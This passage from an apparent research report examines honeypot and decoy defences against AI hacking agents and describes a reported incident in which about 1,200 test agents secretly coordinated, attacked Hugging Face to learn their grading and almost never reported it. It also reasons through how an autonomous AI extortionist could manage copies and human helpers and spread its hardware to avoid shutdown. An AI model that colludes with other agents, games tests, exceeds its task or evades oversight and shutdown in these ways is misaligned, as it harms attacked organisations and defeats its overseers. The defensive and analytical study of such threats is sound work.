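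They therefore built a decoy that grows during the attack. When the agent requests a file that does not exist yet, a small language model generates one that fits what the agent has already seen. A separate program records what was generated so that the file looks the same next time. They tested the decoy on 15 web applications and four attacker models, with three attempts per combination. It absorbed about half of the agents' actions, and no agent exploited a real target.

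Another adaptive honeypot was much less effective. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested it against eight agents in an application that also had a real flaw. The agents' success rate fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026). In both systems, agents could still reach the real flaw, so the defence worked only while they preferred the bait.

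Roh and colleagues designed a defence that takes this choice away:

1. Before any attack, an AI model reads the application's code, predicts where attackers will strike, and plans fake pages and credentials.
2. A router, the program that decides where each request goes, watches every visitor. It treats a visitor as an attacker if he uses a planted credential, opens a fake page or attacks one of the predicted weak points.
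3. From then on, the router sends that visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application.

The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this test. The researchers told both attackers to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts. The table shows how many real applications each one compromised.

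| Attacker and tasks | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 tasks used to develop the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX on the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX on 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX exploited the copy instead of the real application in 14 of the 40 older tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. On the older tasks, the router identified ARTEX after a median of six requests, or about 27 seconds. Anything an attacker does before being identified still reaches the real application.

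The results come from one run per task, and nine of ARTEX's defended runs on the older tasks were invalid or missing. The researchers also didn't compare their system with one that simply blocks the visitors it identifies, which might protect the application just as well. The design depends on the router keeping track of each visitor, so the router would treat an attacker that returned under a new identity as a new visitor.

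The planning typically cost little more than $2 per application, which a school could afford. But the AI planner needs the application's code, which the school may not have for software it bought.

### Bait in the attacker's path

Some of a decoy's apparent success may belong to ordinary security work done at the same time. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the two. He gave a small language model the task of exporting records from a test service that leaked a working key on one of its pages. He ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions:

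- With the leak in place, the model stole the records every time.
- With the page closed, it never did.
- With a planted key on the page, it never did either, but in 19 of the 20 sessions it used the planted key, and the system cut it off.

All the measurable prevention therefore came from closing the leak, and the planted key added detection. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi had left decoys beside a real leaked key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored all of them and exported the records in six requests. He concludes that decoys must be placed where the attacker has to look. Symantec's decoy AI service succeeded in much the same way, because it offered the computing power the agent was looking for.

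Ghifiardi also connected a honeypot's alarm to the access controls of a test service in Google's cloud. The system blocked an attacker about 0.3 seconds after it logged in to the honeypot, even though it held a valid key. All 100 requests from a legitimate client went through.

But legitimate AI agents can also fall for decoys. In one test, an agent with the correct key in its instructions found a planted key, chose it instead and lost its access. An alarm from a decoy used to be strong evidence of an intruder because employees had no reason to touch one. It becomes weaker evidence as companies let more agents explore their systems.

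All of Ghifiardi's agents ran on small models, with 4 billion or 9.7 billion weights, so his results may not apply to the models that the best-equipped attackers use.

### JADEPUFFER acted on planted text

The clearest evidence about planted text from outside the laboratory is that JADEPUFFER's agent acted on some. Clark reports that it did so again in sessions weeks apart, but he does not say what the text was or what the agent did.

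This doesn't show that planted text can control such an agent, because if the text pointed to a password, a human intruder might have followed it too. The repetition is more useful to defenders, because it suggests the operator had either not noticed the behaviour or not corrected it.

Clark thinks defenders could also use the comments in the agent's code to detect an attack and decide how urgent it is. An attacker could prevent this fairly easily by telling the agent not to write comments.

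### Do traps replace the lost human weaknesses?

Decoy systems can only partly trap an AI attacker. An informant or a leaked chat can expose a whole gang, and Matveev's old passwords led to his name, but a decoy normally alerts one victim to an attack in progress. It may reveal which model is attacking, but not where the model is running or who is paying for it.

An AI can nevertheless be fooled in stranger ways than a person. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks in which it faced decoys. Five of those 30 reports also described something else as a decoy. Roh and colleagues compare this to a questionnaire study in which models said they had recognised a trap and acted on it anyway.

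Such mistakes would cost an extortionist money. If it sent the victim planted files as proof of the theft, the victim would recognize them as fakes and have no reason to pay for their deletion.

Copies of one AI model tend to share its flaws, so a planted note that fools one copy should fool many. By contrast, police can't infer from one ransomware affiliate's vanity that the next affiliate is vain. Defenders can also test their traps on the same model before an attack, at least if it is publicly available, whereas police could not test theirs on a copy of a human criminal such as LockBitSupp.

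But copies can also share lessons. ARTEX keeps a database that persists between tasks, and in 147 of 176 recorded runs its tools returned notes from other tasks. The researchers did not intend this, and they can't tell whether the notes helped or misled ARTEX. An extortionist that recorded every decoy it met could warn its copies as quickly as defenders could set new ones.

### Will better models see through decoys?

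Decoys may not keep their advantage, because attackers are already learning to recognize them. Pasquini and colleagues describe Rouxii, an AI hacking tool that correctly identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in its 80 runs against decoys, while ARTEX often reported one. This suggests that stronger models are harder to fool, but the two attackers differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

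However, Opus didn't have to believe the fake secrets for the defence to work. Opus's successes still fell from 26 to five, because the router reacted to what Opus touched. Detecting an attacker depends less on fooling it than delaying it does. An agent usually has to contact a machine before it can judge whether the machine is real, and inside a private network that contact is enough to raise the alarm.

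If a network has 50 real machines and ten decoys, an attacker that visits ten machines at random has about a 14% chance of missing every decoy. A cleverer attacker improves its odds only if it can tell decoys from real machines at a distance or already knows the layout. The calculation doesn't apply to honeypots on the public internet, where harmless scanners connect all the time.

JADEPUFFER got as far as it did by trying default passwords and old flaws, which look much like decoys. An agent that avoided everything suspiciously easy would miss many real openings, and one that checked each opening carefully would work more slowly.

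Planted instructions will probably become less effective at influencing an AI attacker, and fixed decoys will waste less of its time. Decoys should stay useful as alarms for longer, provided that defenders keep them from looking alike.

### Should detection come first?

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue in a May report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, that governments should prioritise detecting AI attackers. Their main reason is that other responses depend on detection. A company can't remove an intruder it hasn't noticed, and policymakers can't judge the threat without knowing how many AI attacks there are.

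They expect detection to become harder. Agents can vary their methods, so a pattern learned from one attack may not match the next. An attacker can also spread its work over several companies' models, and it could strike many organisations at once and overwhelm the people who investigate alarms. The report says that no single method will be enough and proposes several:

- Agents that connect to critical infrastructure would carry a verifiable identifier.
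- AI systems would sort through the alarms.
- Governments and charities would fund research on honeypots for agents, and organisations that already run honeypots would start collecting data on them.
- AI companies and other providers would report attacks in a standard form and share information through a new international exchange.

An extortionist wouldn't willingly carry an identifier, but it would stand out without one if legitimate agents had them. Identifiers would also help with Ghifiardi's false alarm, because the company could ask the agent's owner what had happened before treating the agent as an intruder.

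Detection matters most for flaws that nobody has found or had time to fix. Known flaws should be fixed first, and JADEPUFFER entered through one that had been public for more than a year. Ghifiardi's comparison seems to support putting fixes ahead of detection, since closing the leak prevented every theft without any detection, but he knew where the leak was. Companies often don't know where their flaws are, and Roh and colleagues' defence worked without information about which flaw the attacker would use.

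A decoy also needs someone or something to respond to its alarm. The attacker in the British schools was active for nine days, long enough for staff to have acted on an alarm. An agent that needs only a few hours might finish overnight, before anyone read the alarm. An automatic block would be fast enough, but it would sometimes stop a legitimate agent. Ghifiardi's system blocked clients for 15 minutes at a time, which limits the harm from a mistake but gives staff little time to investigate.

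## Would an AI be betrayed by its copies or its human helpers?

Human gangs have lost money and secrets to their own members. An AI extortionist might avoid this by working with copies of itself, but only if the copies were loyal and it needed no human helpers.

### Why copies might not cheat each other

BlackCat's leaders robbed their affiliate because money in his wallet was worth nothing to them. Two copies of an AI that both want more computing power for the whole group would gain nothing by robbing each other, so they would need no contract, deposit or court to prevent it.

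The calculation behind BlackCat's theft changes if copies value each other's money. Let *w* be the value one copy puts on a dollar held by another, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as its own). Stealing a share *S* then gains only (1 − *w*)*S*. If *w* is 0.9, stealing the $19.8 million that BlackCat took would be worth $1.98 million to a copy, less than the $2.2 million cut it would get from one more ransom of the same size. So the copies' aims don't have to match exactly to deter theft, provided that they expect to keep working together.

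Copies might also be honest with each other because they think alike. A copy tempted to cheat can expect another copy in the same position to reason the same way and cheat it too.

Both arguments can fail. Copies given different instructions may have different goals, and each may pursue only its own task. Copies with different information may make different decisions. A group might also include models from several companies, with no shared aims. An intruder could also pose as a copy. If the AI used an open-weight model, police could download the same model and run a genuine copy that worked for them.

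### What OpenAI's agents did for one another

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides unusually detailed evidence. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines those messages and the agents' recorded reasoning. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

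The agents weren't extorting anyone. Many had test tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and they were trying to find out from Hugging Face's systems how OpenAI graded the test.

The agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and the researchers noticed none that used the others' work without contributing. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left. The newcomer later directed hundreds of others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with its orders.

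Some agents even risked failing their own tests so that others could learn about the grading. Many of them had little to lose, because they were short on time or thought they were already disqualified. One agent with plenty of time left still agreed to take the risk, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Others put their own results first. One agent proposed an experiment of this kind, then cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Another promised to run one, tried to delay it by two hours and apparently gave in after a third agent pressed it. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, so copies don't always make the same choice.

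The agents probably cooperated more out of shared interests than loyalty. The researchers had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grading or access to the grading system, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The researchers didn't check these labels closely.

Figures from OpenAI fit this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could solve a task alone had less reason to look for help.

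Information about grading is also easy to share because an agent that shares it still has it, whereas two copies can't both spend the same ransom dollar. The incident is therefore weak evidence of whether copies would divide money honestly.

Training may also have made the models more cooperative. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to its report, some models had learned during training to use improvised channels, and training then reinforced the habit. An extortionist built on a model without that training might cooperate less.

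### Did any agent refuse or tell a human?

About 500 agents used the message board but didn't join the attack. Few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly, leaving at most about 50 that might have refused. The rest of the 500 were probably not using the board during the attack.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen logins. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but gave up the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation.

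Such cases were rare, although many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent is known to have alerted a human. The researchers searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, where most active agents were taking part in the attack. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, because a security monitoring tool raised an alarm.

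The search could have missed an objector. The researchers had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' conduct too kindly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only events up to 13 July, although agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems after that date.

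If none of 1,200 agents reported the attack, the true chance of an agent reporting it could still be as high as about 0.25% (a 95% upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ 1,200). At that rate, the chance of at least one informer would be about 5% in a group of 20 copies and about 92% in a group of 1,000. These figures assume that the agents decide independently, which copies may not do.

An easy way to report might have changed the outcome, since the lack of one deterred some agents that considered reporting. A developer could build a reporting channel into its own systems, but a criminal or an autonomous AI would have no reason to.

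### How would copies recognise an impostor?

The agents trusted strangers quickly. Newcomers to the message board often joined whatever work was under way and took orders from agents they had never dealt with. Anyone who could write on the board could use any name.

This caused trouble on 13 July, when an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages digitally. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they signed 429 messages that day.

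A signature of this kind shows that the same author wrote two messages, but not that the author belongs to the group, since an infiltrator could also publish a key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Police could probably have infiltrated these agents easily. A more careful AI could give each copy a key before starting it, so an infiltrator would first have to capture a machine that held one.

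Two agents that run on the same model aren't necessarily on the same side. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues used other GPT-5.6 Sol agents to investigate it. The researchers found no case in which their agents had lied to protect the attackers, but they couldn't rule it out.

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so a group containing two models cooperated. But both models came from OpenAI, which trains its leading models to work together. Models from rival companies might trust each other less, or might follow whatever messages they read.

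The agents were less loyal to the people running them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks. A criminal who set up many agents to extort companies could have the same problem, and the agents might cooperate with each other on something he hadn't asked for.

### What could a human helper do to an AI?

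An AI might need a person to pass an identity check, move money through a bank or install its hardware. That person could steal from it, inform on it or be arrested.

North Korea's remote workers show that a largely automated operation can still need local help. Its operatives reportedly got IT jobs at more than 320 companies in the United States. AI tools helped them get hired, and Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the work. But the operatives needed people in the US to run laptop farms, which keep employers' laptops switched on so that a worker abroad appears to be in America.

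The helper needs little skill but must have a real address, which police can visit. These helpers were working for people, so the case doesn't show that anyone would knowingly work for an AI. But an AI could hide that it was an AI, as the North Korean workers hid their location.

A helper who moves money has an obvious opportunity to steal it. Suppose an AI receives a $400,000 ransom every 17 months and pays 10% to a money mule, someone who passes criminal money through his own account. The mule earns $40,000 for each honest transfer but could gain another $360,000 by keeping the whole ransom. Earning that much in fees would take nine more ransoms, or almost 13 years. Smaller transfers would reduce the temptation but leave more records.

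The AI would have few ways to punish a human helper who betrayed it. It couldn't sue, and it would need another human to threaten the helper in person. It could report the helper to the police, but he could then tell them where the money was meant to go.

The HACCA researchers warn that human helpers could steal an AI's chips or blackmail it by threatening to shut down its computers. A helper who can shut down those computers has more power over the AI than an affiliate had over LockBit, whose leader could work without any one affiliate.

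An AI could reduce the damage any one helper could do by spreading its hardware over several sites, but it would then need more helpers. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of being caught or turning against it in a year. With one helper at one site, the AI has a 5% chance of losing everything. With 20 helpers at 20 equal sites, it has about a 64% chance of losing at least one site, though it would lose 5% of its hardware on average. It would be much less likely to lose everything, unless a captured helper led police to the others, which could happen if the same account paid them all.

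Police could offer helpers rewards, threaten them with prison, pose as people willing to help or arrest them abroad if they travelled.

These tactics would usually do less damage to an AI than to a gang. When police arrest a skilled affiliate, the gang loses someone who can break into networks, while an AI that loses a helper keeps its skills and can look for a replacement. The arrest would hurt the AI mainly through what the helper knew and any accounts or machines in his name.

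A helper who believed he had an ordinary job would know less and would have no reason to fear arrest. He might also be more willing to talk, since he would have no crime to hide. Even someone who had only installed computers could tell police where the machines were.

### How much help would it need?

An AI with modest aims could probably avoid most human helpers, but larger ambitions would expose it to more people.

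| What the AI wants | Help it would probably need | Human levers that return |
|---|---|---|
| A few rented or stolen processors, paid for in cryptocurrency | Possibly none | Few or none |
| Ordinary money in a bank | Someone who lends an identity or moves the money | Theft, rewards for informing and fear of arrest |
| Hundreds of processors on a long contract | People to set up a company and pass credit and export checks | The same, with company records that identify them |
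| Its own data centre | Buyers, installers and a landlord | The same, with people who can steal or unplug the machines |

Extortion alone may not require much human help, since one ransom could pay for a small system for years. An AI would find it much harder to work without people if it tried to attack hundreds of companies at once or build hardware that no provider could switch off.

As models get better at passing identity checks, an AI could do without some of these helpers. But someone would still have to install any machines it owned, at least until robots could do the work.
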